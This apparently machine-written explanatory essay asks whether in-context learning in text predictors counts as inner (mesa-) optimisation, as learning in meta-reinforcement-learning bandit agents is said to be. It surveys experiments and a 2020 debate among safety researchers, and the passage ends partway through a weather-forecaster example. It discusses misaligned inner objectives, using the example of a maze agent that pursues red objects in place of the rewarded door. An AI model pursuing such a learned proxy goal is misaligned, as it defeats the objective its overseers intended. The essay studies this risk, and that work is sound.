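# Is in-context learning in text predictors inner optimisation, as learning inside reinforcement-learning agents is said to be?

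## What is in-context learning, and what would make it inner optimisation?

In-context learning happens when a language model gets better at a task as it reads examples, while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, made the effect widely known. Some agents that learn by trial and error show something similar. After researchers freeze an agent's weights and give it an unfamiliar problem, its choices still improve from one attempt to the next.

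In 2020 many writers on AI safety took the reinforcement-learning agents as a sign that training had produced an optimiser inside the network, perhaps with a goal of its own. They mostly saw GPT-3 as a predictor that picks up patterns in text and extends them. The difference in treatment seems odd at first, since both networks improve during use while their weights stay fixed. Whether it is justified depends on what each network computes and on what counts as an optimiser, a word with several meanings in this literature.

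### How the two kinds of network learn

A text predictor takes a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. For a sequence $s_1, \dots, s_{N+1}$, the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(s_{n+1} \mid s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

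where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the model's probabilities. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 pays 0.69 for it; one that gave it 0.01 pays 4.6. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses this loss, averaged over many sequences, and reduces it by gradient descent. The training program takes a batch of sequences, works out for each weight which small change would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once and goes on to the next batch. This outer process is base training, and a text predictor that has had no other training is a base model. Nothing in the formula asks for learning from the input. If a model acquires that ability, it does so because the ability lowers the loss.

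A frozen network's weights stay the same from one input to the next, while its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes layer by layer, depend on the particular text it is given. The network must therefore hold anything it learns from its input in its activations. "Inner learning" here means any adaptation of this kind, in predictors or agents, and implies nothing about goals.

Reinforcement learning trains a network, called the agent, to choose actions. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The agent's policy maps what it has observed so far to probabilities over actions, and training adjusts the weights so that the policy collects more reward on average. A standard small example is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payout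 rates, where the agent must find a good machine without wasting too many pulls on bad ones. If the network has a memory and trains on many different bandits, it can become able to explore a bandit and settle on a good machine without further changes to its weights. This is the simplest case of meta-reinforcement learning.

### What the GPT-3 paper found, and what it left open

Here is a short prompt of the kind that produces in-context learning:

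```
engard = garden
owwind = window
etmark = market
ersilv =
```

The prompt never states the rule (move the first two letters to the end), but a capable model continues with "silver". Practitioners call this kind of prompt few-shot. A one-shot prompt has one worked example, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights, on dozens of tasks in all three conditions. The model's input could hold 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. The most informative tests here are five word puzzles, which the researchers designed to be unlike anything in ordinary text. Each puzzle used 10,000 common English words, and the few-shot prompts had 100 examples. The scores are the percentages of words that GPT-3 recovered exactly.

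| Puzzle | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove random symbols between letters | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Undo cycled letters | 3.66 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Anagram, first and last two letters in place | 8.91 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Anagram, only first and last letter in place | 2.28 | 8.62 | 15.1 |
| Reverse the word | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Larger models also got more out of each added example than smaller ones did.

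Brown and colleagues described two loops. In the outer loop, which is base training, the model acquires a broad set of skills and pattern-recognition abilities. In the inner loop, which runs within a single sequence, the model uses those abilities to adapt to the task in the prompt or to recognise it. They called the whole arrangement meta-learning and used "in-context learning" only for the inner loop. They named RL², a 2016 method for meta-reinforcement learning, as the closest earlier work, because there too the adaptation happens in activations while an outer loop sets the weights. The comparison between GPT-3 and reinforcement-learning agents therefore dates from the GPT-3 paper. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still explains in-context learning in terms of two loops, and *Context Collapse* (2026) defines it, much as Brown and colleagues did, as learning from examples in the input with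 no update to the parameters.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that "adapt to or recognise" is broad. In a footnote, they explain that they use "meta-learning" without taking a position on whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises a pattern from base training. In their discussion of limitations, they describe a spectrum from test examples that closely match the training data to skills learned entirely afresh, and they suspect that GPT-3's place on it varies by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate in base training. They thought the word puzzles were more likely to be new, since the model could rarely do them zero-shot and such strings are unlikely to occur in the training text, but they could not confirm this.

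That inference is weaker than it looks, because a model can fail zero-shot either because it lacks the skill or because a bare instruction leaves the format unclear. Brown and colleagues say the unclear format can make the zero-shot setting unfairly hard even for people. The jump from 8 to 45 per cent with a single example could come mostly from clarifying the format. The reversed words also weaken the inference, since a hundred examples of a very simple rule did almost nothing. This is partly because tokens typically hold a large part of a word, so the model does not see letters directly, but the inner loop evidently cannot acquire just any rule.

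Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. This is good evidence that GPT-3 did not rely on a memorised table of sums but, again, it does not show whether GPT-3 learned to add from the examples in the prompt or only inferred from them that it should add.

### An optimiser searches

Learning is different from optimising, at least on the definition that most of the safety literature starts from. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or something similar for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents inside itself. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through settings of the weights for those with a low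 loss. So is a planning program that compares routes by length.

If gradient descent happens to find a network that runs a search of its own, there are two optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call the outer one the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is their counterpart to "meta", for the level below). "Inner optimiser" means the same as "mesa-optimiser". The base objective is the standard by which base training selects networks, which is expected reward for an agent and next-token loss for a text predictor. The inner objective is the standard by which the network ranks its own options. Programmers write the base objective but not the inner one, which is whatever objective led to good performance during training.

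The two can therefore differ. In an example from the same paper, an agent is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, and in training every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things do equally well in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the second agent may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door.

The definition excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search; its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues think the same is true of ordinary image classifiers, which are optimised for accuracy by training but generally don't optimise anything themselves. Acting as if it were maximising something isn't enough to make a system an optimiser, because even the bottle cap perfectly maximises an objective that gives 1 for doing exactly what the cap does and 0 for anything else.

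So whether a network is an optimiser depends on the algorithm inside it, and its behaviour alone does not settle the question. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger gave the main reason for defining the term this way. A network with an internal objective and one with a bundle of heuristics can behave identically throughout training but very differently in a new situation. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour, and that a behavioural definition might be easier to reason with because researchers can say little about the insides of networks. Hubinger agreed about selection, but replied that when two networks behave alike in training, the loss does not distinguish them, so which one training produces depends on its bias towards some internal structures over others. Reasoning about that bias requires knowing what an optimiser looks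 like on the inside.

This definition seems to capture what we want to know, but it is hard to apply. The 2019 paper acknowledges that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", and that it would be hard to tell, with the interpretability tools of the time, whether a given model is one. This matters here because GPT-3's rising accuracy and a frozen agent's rising reward are both facts about behaviour, so under this definition they neither show an inner optimiser nor rule one out.

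It is a little surprising, then, that Hubinger and colleagues singled out meta-reinforcement learning systems as the existing systems closest to inner optimisation. They cite two papers, one of them the paper on RL². From the other, they report a behavioural argument that the network must be running a learning procedure of its own because it copes with very varied environments without retraining. The same argument would have applied to GPT-3, which did not yet exist.

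### Steering without search

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* objected that the 2019 definition covers only half of what people mean by optimisation. The essay distinguishes selection from control. A search algorithm performs selection. It constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, tries another, and eventually outputs one. The candidates it discards use up only computing time. A heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and actuators, performs control. It has only one flight, so it can't try the alternatives, and each correction changes what it can do next.

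A thermostat is one of the simplest controllers. It turns on the heat when it senses that a room is too cold, without comparing options. It stores a target temperature, but Demski points out that similar feedback systems need not. Plants, for example, achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings with no apparent representation of a goal. A missile might keep a simple model of its target's position but steer by formula, in which case it has no "goal" in the 2019 sense. A chess program is both a controller and a search process, because each move counts in the actual game and the program chooses it by searching through possible moves. Demski thinks systems start to look like agents somewhere before they use search in this way, and warns that a powerful controller without search might still be severely misaligned.

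The bandit problem is one of Demski's harder cases because the machines do not change from pull to pull, which makes it resemble a search through a fixed set of options. Demski still classes it as control, since the agent receives the payout of every pull and has to weigh what it might learn against what it might lose. So one of the agents with frozen weights could handle bandits very well, and count as a controller, without ever comparing candidate plans inside the network. The distinction is not sharp. Demski ends the essay "still somewhat confused" about it, and suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. But even a rough distinction is enough to show that we cannot infer that an agent searches just because it gets better at earning reward.

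### When any learned learner counts

A third usage comes from researchers who study transformers, the network design behind GPT-3 and most large language models. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict artificial number sequences and found evidence that the networks fit a small linear model to each sequence as they read it, by something like gradient descent. They call this mechanism a "mesa-optimizer" to stress that it arose from training rather than design. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) applies the term to a simpler case. It proves that, under a condition on the data, a simplified one-layer transformer learns to carry out a single step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem, and it calls the trained network a mesa-optimiser for that reason.

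There is some justification for calling this search in the 2019 sense, since gradient descent counts as search there. But a single step examines no alternatives, and a layer can carry it out without computing the loss that the step reduces, so it may not meet the requirement that the objective be explicitly represented.

The prefix "mesa" has since moved further from its original meaning. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built language models of up to a billion weights around a "Mesa layer". At every token, this layer runs a standard equation solver to find the linear model that best fits the context so far. Almost anyone would call this optimisation, but engineers built it in, whereas the 2019 term was coined for optimisation that emerges from training without being designed.

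### Three questions

Much of the disagreement about GPT-3 and the agents comes from confusing different questions. One is whether the network learns, meaning that it acquires something from its input that its weights did not already contain. The word puzzles are relevant to this question but don't settle it. Another is whether the network optimises, meaning that it searches among options for those that score well on an internal objective. A network can learn without optimising if it merely applies a fixed and very good rule for turning a history into predictions, and a chess program can search for good moves without learning anything.

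Even if in-context learning does optimise, it may not optimise an outcome in the world. The Mesa layer minimises the error of a small linear model fitted to the text so far, which it can do without changing anything outside the network. Nor does changing the world require search, since a thermostat changes the temperature of a room without any. The inner optimisers that most concerned Hubinger and colleagues in 2019 were those whose objectives and search methods carry over to the real world, and a network could fit the looser definitions completely without being one of them.

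## What do reinforcement-learning agents do once their weights are frozen?

Most claims about these agents go back to two 2016 papers that used nearly the same method: *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, and *RL²*, by Duan, Schulman and colleagues.

Both groups used a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step the network received the current observation, if the task had one, along with its last action and the reward that followed. The training program drew a task at random from a family of related tasks, cleared the hidden state and let the network play for a set period. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the weights to raise the total reward over that period, and the program then drew another task. After many rounds, the researchers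 froze the weights and tested the network on new tasks.

Since the program clears the hidden state between tasks but keeps the weights, the weights can store whatever helps across the whole family. Facts about one particular task have to go into the hidden state. In symbols, the network picks its action with probabilities

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid H_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the history of the current task: every observation up to step $t$, and every earlier action and reward. With $\theta$ frozen, this is a conditional model, a fixed mapping from a history to probabilities for what comes next. The behaviour changes only because the history keeps growing.

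### The two-armed bandit

The simplest experiment in the 2016 paper by Wang and colleagues used a slot machine with two arms, each giving a reward of 1 or 0. For each episode, the program drew each arm's chance of reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then kept both chances fixed for 100 pulls. A network with 48 memory units trained on 20,000 such episodes. It then played 300 new ones with the learning rate set to zero, receiving only its last reward, last action and the number of the pull.

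The researchers scored it by cumulative regret,

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

where $\mu^*$ is the payout rate of the better arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ the rate of the arm chosen at pull $t$. If the arms pay at rates of 0.75 and 0.25, each pull of the worse one adds 0.5, whether or not it happens to pay.

They compared the network with three bandit methods designed by people, each of which scores every arm and pulls the one with the highest score. UCB (upper confidence bound) scores an arm by its average payout plus a bonus that shrinks as the arm gets more pulls. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payout rate and uses a random draw from it as the score. The Gittins method uses an index that includes the value of what further pulls might teach. The Gittins method is the best possible strategy when the game never ends and later rewards count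 for steadily less.

The network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, and higher regret than Gittins. I would not put much weight on the ranking, because the plotted result averages the best five of 100 training configurations, chosen on half of the test episodes and scored on the other half. Also, as Duan and colleagues point out, the published algorithms are mostly designed for low regret in the very long run, which leaves some room to beat them in a short game.

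The control experiment is more informative. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's input and changed nothing else, performance fell to chance, as it had to. Before any pull, each arm has an expected payout of 0.5, and a player who never sees a reward has no basis for changing that estimate. Such a player can expect 50 payouts in 100 pulls whatever it does, while one who knew the better arm from the start would expect about 67. Everything the network earned above 50 therefore depended on rewards it had seen in that episode, and with the weights frozen, only the hidden state could have stored that information. This is learning in the sense that matters here, but it is narrow, because base training had already fixed the family of bandits and the network only had to identify which member it was facing.

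Duan and colleagues ran experiments on larger bandit problems. The table gives some of the average total rewards, with the trained network's in the last column. The "greedy" player always chooses the arm with the best average reward so far.

| Game | Random | Greedy | Thompson | UCB | Gittins | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pulls, 5 arms | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 pulls, 10 arms | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
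| 500 pulls, 50 arms | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In the shortest game, the greedy rule scores about as well as any other strategy, so a good score there is almost no evidence of how the network chooses its actions. In the middle-length game, the network scores well above the greedy rule, so it is unlikely to be using a rule that crude.

In the longest game it fell well short of Gittins. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network without reward, using supervised learning to reproduce the Gittins method's choices. This network played as well as Gittins, so they concluded that the shortfall came from the reinforcement-learning algorithm and not the network. The result also matters for the comparison with text predictors, because it means that a network can acquire this sort of inner learning just by learning to predict what a good player does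 next.

Networks that score equally well can still work differently inside. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks on the same decision task with either reinforcement or supervised learning. The reward-trained networks often represented the stimulus by sustained oscillations, while the supervised ones nearly always settled into a fixed pattern of activity. The task did not require learning anything new at test time, so this result is only indirect evidence about bandits.

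### Paying for information

Another game in the 2016 paper has eleven arms and only five pulls. Among the first ten arms, one pays 5 and the rest pay 1. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals which arm pays 5 (a payout of 0.2 means arm two pays 5). A first pull on one of the first ten arms earns 1.4 on average, while the eleventh earns only 0.55. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and used its other four pulls on the arm that pays 5, for an average total of 20.55.

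A two-step rule is enough to play this game perfectly, though the behaviour looks like forethought. The informative arm was number eleven in every episode, so the agent could simply pull arm eleven and then keep pulling the arm it points to. All the weighing of pros and cons could have happened during base training, leaving the frozen network to work out only which arm the payout indicates.

Exploration in general is weaker evidence of forethought than one might expect. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), a transformer agent earned more than Thompson sampling on three-armed bandits. When training gave the agent no credit for rewards in later episodes, it still explored, with no appreciable loss of performance. Such training gives an agent no reason to sacrifice immediate reward for information, so we can't conclude from its exploration that it is weighing one against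 the other.

### The two-step task

The experiment that comes closest to testing for search is one that neuroscientists designed to distinguish two ways people might learn from reward. A model-free learner keeps a value for each action and raises it when a reward follows. A model-based learner knows where its actions tend to lead and looks ahead to work out their values.

In the version that Wang and colleagues used in 2016, the agent chooses between two actions, left and right. The left action leads to the left room 75 per cent of the time and to the right room otherwise, and the right action does the reverse. One room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The better room changes from episode to episode, but the odds that each action leads to each room stay the same.

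Suppose the agent goes right but, unusually, lands in the left room and gets a reward there. A model-free learner becomes more likely to go right again, because going right led to a reward. A model-based learner becomes more likely to go left, because that is the usual way to the room where it got the reward. Researchers therefore measure how often a learner repeats its last choice after common and rare transitions, each with and without a reward.

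The frozen network clearly showed the model-based pattern, even though a model-free algorithm had trained it. Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, which proposes that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex in much the same way. They found the pattern in eight separately trained networks. In one of these networks, they also found that the prediction errors, the differences between predicted and actual reward, closely matched those predicted by a model-based algorithm ($r^2 = 0.89$) and did not match those predicted by a model-free algorithm at all.

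So the network's choices and expectations both reflect how actions lead to rooms, but it may not be looking ahead. The 2016 paper warns that other readings are possible and cites Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015). *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* simulated players that never plan and still produce the model-based pattern. One treats the last trial as a cue and learns a habit for each cue, such as "after a reward in the left room, go left". Another estimates which room is currently the good one and has a fixed response to each estimate. Both earned more than an ordinary model-free learner, so training on reward would favour them too.

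The 2016 task is simple enough that we can write down its best policy. The player keeps a count that starts at zero, adding one after a reward in the left room or a miss in the right room, and subtracting one after a miss in the left room or a reward in the right. Each event that adds one is nine times as likely if the left room is the good one, and each event that subtracts one is nine times as likely if the right room is, so the count holds everything the history reveals about which room is good. The player goes left when the count is positive and right when it is negative. A player who follows this rule will switch to left after a lucky reward in the left room, just as a planner would, but without imagining or comparing possible futures. The rule already incorporates the fact that going left usually leads to the left room.

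Wang and colleagues partly answered this in 2018. They checked how earlier trials affected the network's choices, and argued that the pattern rules out one model-free alternative. The pattern does count against a habit that depends only on the last trial, but I don't see that it counts against a player who keeps a running estimate, because that player's choices also depend on earlier trials.

Neuroscientists have since made the test harder. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap, so a fixed link from the rewarding room to the right action stops working. This makes it a better test for animals. It would be less decisive for a network trained on thousands of such swaps, because the network could track two hidden facts instead of one and still succeed with a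 fixed response to each of their four combinations.

*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Li, Benna and Mattar, 2025) gives an idea of how little memory such behaviour needs. The study fitted very small recurrent networks to the choices of individual animals. Two units were about enough for rats in a two-step task with fixed transitions, and four units did best for mice in the version with swaps. These networks also outperformed more than thirty standard models, including planners, at predicting the choices. The behaviour can clearly come from a very small network, but that doesn't prove that the animals weren't planning, since a planner could also work from two or four numbers.

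### The dispute of August 2020

Safety researchers argued about these results at length after Adam Scholl wrote up an interview with Matthew Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research and a co-author of both Wang papers. Botvinick recalled that the group had trained a recurrent network with one learning algorithm and then noticed that a second had emerged on its own. By this account, all it took was a system with memory, weights trained by reinforcement learning, and a series of related tasks. Scholl found this alarming and read it as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce inner optimisation.

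Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that the results were unsurprising. In a bandit problem the agent cannot see the payout rates, only the results of its own pulls. Any good policy for a problem with hidden facts has to learn, in the sense of basing its actions on what has happened so far. This problem is easy enough that we should expect reinforcement learning to find such a policy, so seeing one should hardly change anyone's mind about inner optimisation. Shah did not mind people calling the outcome a learned learning algorithm, but objected to treating it as news, particularly as news about search, when the papers had mostly reported behaviour. Evan Hubinger agreed that the results revealed nothing about the internal structure of the networks, although the 2019 paper on inner optimisation had named this line of work as the closest existing example.

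I think Shah was right about the main point. The control without reward input practically demonstrates it, since a bandit player that ignores its history cannot beat chance. "Out of thin air" also exaggerated how spontaneously the learning arose. By the 2016 paper, the researchers were deliberately feeding the network its own rewards and training it across related tasks, and they credited Hochreiter and colleagues with doing the same for supervised learning in 2001.

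The argument does depend on training finding the good policy, which it often fails to do. One of the 2016 experiments adapted a task in which monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, only one of which hides food. The network saw two new images in each episode and had to find out which one was rewarded. At the best settings, 43 per cent of training runs with the stronger design reached the performance ceiling, compared with 26 per cent with the simpler one. In the 2018 version, 14 of 50 networks reached it. Shah allowed for such exceptions, which bear on how reliably training produces inner learning but not on search.

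Scholl's best counterexample was another agent from Duan and colleagues, trained to find a target in randomly generated mazes. Each layout stayed the same for several attempts, so the ideal agent would explore on the first and go straight to the target on the later ones. Scholl found it hard to imagine an agent doing this quickly and reliably without something that deserved to be called search. The agent must be searching in the everyday sense, but it does so by walking through the maze and gets a small penalty for every step, so in Demski's terms this is control, not selection. Search in the 2019 sense would mean comparing routes internally before taking one, and good navigation does not show that an agent does this.

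### More than play-the-winner

Someone else in the discussion suggested that the network might be following a very simple heuristic of mostly picking whichever image has been rewarded most lately and occasionally picking at random. An even simpler rule is enough for the image task. One image always gives a reward and the other never does, so "stay after a reward, switch after a loss" is perfect from the second choice onwards. To follow this rule, the network only has to remember which image it chose.

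In a bandit with uncertain payouts, the same rule plays badly because, after a single miss, it abandons even an arm that has paid on 20 of 25 pulls. Research in 2020 concluded that the trained networks track much more than the last winner, enough to act roughly as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. In the two-armed bandit, this requires little information. An arm with $w$ wins and $l$ misses has an expected payout rate of $(w+1)/(w+l+2)$, so a player needs only two counts per arm and the number of pulls left.

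Findings from inside the networks mostly support that answer. In 2018, Wang and colleagues trained networks on bandits whose payout rates drifted, sometimes slowly and sometimes fast. With their weights frozen, the networks relied more on recent results when the rates were changing quickly, and about 37 per cent of their units tracked how changeable the rates were. Their effective learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to update their weights in training. The hidden state was therefore not running a copy of the outer algorithm.

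*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) examines a network's hidden state more directly. The network drew noisy samples of the value of two or three snacks before choosing one. A Bayesian observer would need to keep an estimate of each snack's value and a measure of that estimate's certainty. A simple linear formula could recover both from the hidden state almost perfectly. Successive samples also changed the hidden state less and less, as they should when each one adds less to what is already known.

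The match is not always this good. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) found that the recurrent layers of trained networks differed considerably from the smallest summary of the history that would allow ideal play. In an "oracle" bandit, only networks with an added prediction module learned the ideal policy. *The Uniqueness of Agent Beliefs in Meta and Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a finding that whether an agent learns to adapt or settles for a fixed heuristic depends on how uncertain the environment is, how complex the task is, and how long the agent has to play. This would explain some of the variety. Agents could therefore follow a simple rule on some other task, even though that suggestion was wrong about most of these bandits.

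### Where search might come in

Even a network that keeps perfect counts may have a fixed response to every combination of them, and so learn without searching. If an agent did plan, that still wouldn't let an observer identify its objective from its behaviour. *The Uniqueness of Agent Beliefs* notes that different combinations of a reward function and a model of the world can produce the same behaviour.

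Chen and colleagues come nearest to showing search in a frozen network. Besides ordinary actions, their network could take "mental actions", which let it query a separate module about an option before committing itself, for a small penalty. In a planning task with several steps, it learned to make these queries in an order that resembled best-first search, a standard method that always examines the most promising branch next. The weights were frozen at test time, so the hidden state was directing the search. But the researchers had supplied both the mental actions and the module that answered them. The bandit and two-step agents had neither, so to search they would have had to build equivalents inside the hidden state, even though a few running counts can solve their tasks.

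## Why did learning look harmless in GPT-3 and purposeful in agents?

Abram Demski asked this in his August 2020 essay *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control*. Safety researchers were treating the bandit agents as examples of inner optimisation, but Demski had seen only speculative remarks about inner optimisation in GPT-3, though the evidence in both cases was of the same kind.

The essay started from the agents. It used the distinction in *Selection vs Control* to separate trained networks that search, which it called mesa-searchers, from those that steer without search, which it called mesa-controllers. Mesa-controllers had seemed less worrying to Demski because they do not plan strategically from a model of the world in the same way. The agents cast doubt on that, because if a network really runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm in its activations, it might adapt to new situations and behave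 in clever ways that its training never covered, whether or not it searches.

Demski at first called these results significant evidence that inner optimisation was already common. Rohin Shah objected in the comments that a bandit player using the results of its earlier choices was no more remarkable than a network looking at the ball in Pong. Demski conceded the point, admitted not having read the paper to see exactly what the researchers did, and changed the essay to say there was only a small amount of evidence. But thinking the matter through had still made Demski expect misaligned inner objectives to be considerably more common.

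This correction makes the agents' learning seem less purposeful, and so more like GPT-3's. The essay considered four reasons for treating the two cases differently.

### Prediction sounds benign

People imagine that GPT-3 learns from its prompt by noticing patterns and extending them, but that an agent learns in order to pursue a goal. Demski called this contrast "completely spurious" because he saw no reason why the inner learner should be more agent-like in one system than in the other. Evan Hubinger agreed, and had long thought that language modelling has everything needed to produce inner optimisers.

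"Completely" may be too strong, because GPT-3's predictions have no effect on the training text that follows, whereas an agent's actions change what happens to it next. Choosing outputs for their consequences therefore doesn't reduce a predictor's loss in base training, but it greatly increases an agent's reward. Someone who thinks training tends to produce whatever it rewards has a reason to expect purpose in agents first.

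In *capybaralet's shortform*, David Krueger (capybaralet) gives another reason to think learning in GPT-3 is harmless. He came to find much weaker the common argument that a model trained to predict what agents write will become an agent, because it holds straightforwardly only if the model has the same inputs and outputs as the agent it predicts. GPT-3 receives and produces only text, whereas someone writing about a walk in the rain saw the rain and moved their legs.

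Krueger's condition does hold in some cases, though. Duan and colleagues trained a network to copy the Gittins method, and the network received the same pulls and payouts as the Gittins player and chose among the same arms. A text predictor that reads a long record of someone's bandit games has nearly the same information and choices as the person who played them.

Neither argument shows that the *learning* is more purposeful in the agent than in the text predictor. After 3 wins and 1 miss, a good bandit player should estimate that the arm pays at a rate of $(3+1)/(4+2)$, or about 0.67. A text predictor reading the record of those four pulls needs the same number to predict the next payout. The agent must then use its estimates to pick an arm, and this is where reward shapes it differently. But as the two-step task showed, a fixed rule can turn estimates into good choices without search.

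It also helps to separate what people should have expected beforehand from what the experiments added. In terms of probabilities,

$$\frac{P(\text{optimiser} \mid \text{improves})}{P(\text{no optimiser} \mid \text{improves})} = \frac{P(\text{optimiser})}{P(\text{no optimiser})} \times \frac{P(\text{improves} \mid \text{optimiser})}{P(\text{improves} \mid \text{no optimiser})}$$

where "improves" means that the network gets better at its task with frozen weights. The differences in training affect the first factor on the right. The experiments can only affect the last one, and if Shah is right that any competent bandit player must improve, that factor is close to 1. A person may reasonably end up more suspicious of agents than of GPT-3, but then the suspicion was there before the bandit results and owes almost nothing to them.

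### Memory between one token and the next

GPT-3 is not a recurrent network. Demski said it has no memory that lasts from one prediction to the next, and considered this a more significant difference. A learner that holds its knowledge in activations seems to need some way to carry them forward, and the researchers who trained the agents had named recurrence as one of three conditions for inner learning to emerge. Demski replied that this was only a hypothesis. If GPT-3 can rebuild everything it has learned from the text at every step and perform just as well, its lack of recurrence should not count against it.

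A commenter on the essay argued that there was no real difference at all. A recurrent network updates its hidden state by a fixed rule, $h_t = g_\theta(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$. Starting from a fixed $h_0$ and applying the rule repeatedly gives

$$h_t = G_\theta(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

so the hidden state is a function of the history, and usually a lossy one, since it has to squeeze a growing history into a fixed set of numbers. A transformer that sees the whole history can in principle compute the same function, provided it is large and deep enough. If its input held only one token, it could not learn from context at all, but neither could a recurrent network without its hidden state.

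Another commenter objected that this is true only if computation is unlimited, and offered a game to prove it. Player A secretly writes down a string $x$ of $n$ bits. Player B then announces a string $y$, and after that a string $z$. Both players know a one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If $y = f(z)$, A's reward is the fraction of bits on which $x$ and $z$ agree. Otherwise, A's reward is 1. B loses whatever A gains.

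B should pick $z$ at random, announce $y = f(z)$, and then reveal $z$. A's guess will match half the bits on average, giving an expected score of 0.5. B can't use the same $z$ every time, because A would learn to guess it and score 1. A recurrent network with a source of random bits can play B's strategy by storing $z$ in its hidden state between the two announcements. A network with no state beyond the visible history would have seen only $y$, so it would have to reverse $f$ to reveal $z$.

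The commenter soon found that putting random bits into the input solves this problem. The history then contains the bits the network used to choose $z$, so a transformer can recalculate $z$ from them when needed. In the same way, a transformer can imitate any recurrent network that uses randomness. The other side also pointed out that recurrent networks are usually deterministic, and the commenter conceded that transformers are no worse than recurrent networks in this respect.

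Even without the repair, the game has little to do with GPT-3 or the bandit agents. It depends on hiding a private random choice from an opponent. Few-shot prompts involve no such choice, and everything a bandit player needs to know is in the record of its pulls and payouts.

Even GPT-3 has a kind of memory, so "no memory" is not quite accurate. A blog post by nostalgebraist, *information flow in transformers*, describes a transformer's working state as a series of memory blocks, around 10 in a small model and 100 or more in a very large one. Each block has a cell for every position in the text. As the computation moves up from one block to the next, each position can read the cells of earlier positions in the block below, so the model can use a result computed at the tenth token when it reaches the five-hundredth. The predictions are the same whether a program stores those cells or recomputes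 them from the text.

Without recurrence, a transformer is limited in how many steps it can compute in sequence, rather than in memory. Information can only move upwards, so the number of layers fixes the longest chain of dependent steps behind a single prediction. In a recurrent network, the chain gets longer with every token. This could matter for a task in which each step needs the result of the one before. It matters much less for a bandit, because a network can add up an arm's wins over all past pulls at once. A transformer also gets around the limit when it writes, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input and can carry an intermediate result. The transformer agent that beat Thompson sampling on three-armed bandits had no recurrent state, which suggests that this sort of learning doesn't require recurrence.

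Another commenter thought the big practical difference was that GPT-3's history is outside its control, while a recurrent memory would be within it. This is true of the words of a prompt, which somebody else wrote, but not of the cells, which GPT-3 computes itself. Base training shapes what it computes at early positions partly by how much this helps at later ones. The claim also fails once the model is generating text, because much of the history is then its own output. Demski raised the related possibility that a lack of recurrence might make an inner learner less likely to be dangerously misaligned, but wasn't sure what to make of it, and the commenters gave no argument that would settle it.

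### A forecaster that gets better at rain

Demski next suggested that both systems may simply have very good models of their data. The essay uses the example of a weather forecaster whose world gradually becomes more complicated. The numbers below are added for illustration.

Suppose that most days are sunny and that rainy days always come in pairs. A forecaster predicts rain after one rainy day and sun after two. To do this it needs to look back two days, which few people would call learning.

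If rainy spells instead vary in length, rain might follow a rainy day with probability 0.8 and a sunny day with probability 0.2. When the trained forecaster is given a single rainy day, its forecast of rain for the next day rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If that next day is rainy too, the forecaster's loss on it is 0.22, instead of 1.61 without the example. In the GPT-3 paper's terms, this could pass for one-shot learning.

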